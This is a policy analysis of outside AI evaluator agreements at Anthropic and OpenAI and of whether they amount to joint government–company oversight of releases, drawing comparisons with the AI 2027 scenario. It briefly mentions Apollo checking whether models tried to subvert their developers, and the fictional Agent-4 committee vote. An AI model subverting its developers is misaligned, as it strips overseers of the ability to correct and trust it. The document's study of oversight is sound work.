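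Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a research non-profit, gives the evaluators more independence. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed. These terms come from *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

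Anthropic is setting up three tiers for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

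METR had already shown that it would criticise Anthropic publicly. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI research and development, and found that that part did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, METR considered a survey on the use of Anthropic's models weak evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. However, METR had no known power to make Anthropic revise the report or change a release.

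OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. The committee in *AI 2027* faced a similar question about a model that a company was already using for its own research.

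Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

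Neither company is known to have given these evaluators a vote on releases, and no government official is part of the arrangement. The companies chose the evaluators and could choose others. It is not publicly known whether the evaluators will share unpublished findings with the US centre or the UK institute. If they do not, the evaluators, who see the most inside a company, may know about a danger that government testers have missed.

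### The case that a committee is taking shape

Governments and developers are arguably building the foundations of a joint committee. They have tested many models together, know whom to contact, and have agreed on ways to handle sensitive information. The 2026 US agreements allow testing in classified settings, where officials could discuss a dangerous finding with company staff who have the necessary clearances. The number of developers' employees with such clearances is not public.

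In *AI 2027*, the government can create its committee without a new law by amending its existing contract with OpenBrain. The real testing agreements are weaker than that contract, but they could serve a similar purpose in an emergency. Adding a release panel to an existing relationship is much easier than finding the right people, getting them security clearances and negotiating access during a crisis.

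The daily talks over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 support this argument, as does Anthropic's later promise to work with the government on future releases. A standing committee could take over that work, and both sides would know in advance who would attend and what evidence they needed.

This argument shows that officials and companies could create a committee quickly, but there is much less evidence that they intend to. When the administration had an opportunity to take a larger role in September, it endorsed audits and board committees inside the companies. The June talks also ended with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick deciding alone to lift the controls.

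### The case for inspection or consultation

The opposing argument is that testers measure a model, while company leaders or senior officials decide what to do with it. Keeping these jobs apart is normal in other industries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets safety standards, as the Associated Press notes. The government can regulate carmakers without giving them seats on a joint committee.

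UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is useful for understanding access, since both kinds of evaluator can see how an organisation works between formal reports, but it is misleading about authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its behaviour, and the bank cannot end the examination over findings it dislikes.

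There is also good reason to keep testers off a committee that approves releases, because someone who has voted for a model may be reluctant to report a fault that makes the vote look like a mistake. *AI 2027* describes a version of this problem, in which the committee votes to continue with Agent-4 and then finds its successor easier to trust, partly because the members "already decided things were probably fine months ago".

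Too much separation between testers and officials also causes problems, because officials may act without hearing from the testers, as they apparently did over Fable 5. A lead tester who attended the officials' meetings without a vote could explain the evidence and would have less reason than a voting member to defend the decision afterwards.

On balance, the current arrangements look more like a separation of testers and decision-makers than an early committee. But "inspection" overstates the testers' position, because inspectors can usually insist on entering, whereas the UK institute and the US centre need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Their work is closer to expert consultation. Lutnick's use of export law was much stronger than either, but it was a unilateral order.

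### What would turn consultation into joint control

A contract could create a joint oversight committee. Suppose Arden and the US government set up a panel of five officials and five company executives that meets every month and reviews every covered frontier model. Arden agrees not to release any of these models without the panel's approval, and a congressional committee receives the minutes. If the contract also specified how the panel reached decisions, the panel would have all six features of a joint oversight committee.

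The rule for a tied vote would determine whether the officials or Arden had a veto. If Arden needed six votes to release Heron, the five officials could stop it by voting together. If the panel needed six votes to *stop* Heron, the officials would need at least one executive's vote. *AI 2027* does not explain how officials and executives divided in its 6–4 votes, so readers cannot tell whether the government could have stopped Agent-4 over the company's united opposition.

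Congress could instead replace consultation with inspection by requiring Arden to admit government evaluators and giving an official the power to delay Heron if the evaluators found a serious fault. Arden's executives could present evidence and appeal, but they would not vote. This arrangement would probably be easier to hold to account because one official would be responsible for the decision. It would also avoid giving the company's leaders a share of public authority, which is one of the dangers in *AI 2027*.

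A contract with a single developer is also weaker when competitors are close behind. The fictional committee supervised a company well ahead of its American competitors. AI Futures Project's newer scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), notes that several companies now seem to be competing for the lead, and it gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind. If a panel delayed Arden's model for six weeks, a competitor a month behind could overtake it.

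Employees of AI companies raised a similar problem in a letter in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to experts, no company could credibly slow down alone, and the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance holding everyone to the same rules at the same time. A joint committee could meet that demand only if it covered all the leading developers.

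That would create a conflict of interest, because Google's executives might then vote on whether Anthropic could release a model that competed with Gemini. The companies could avoid this by letting only the affected developer vote alongside the officials and applying the same safety standards to everyone. In *AI 2027*, the President removes the conflict by using the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of OpenBrain's competitors, whose leaders then join its committee.
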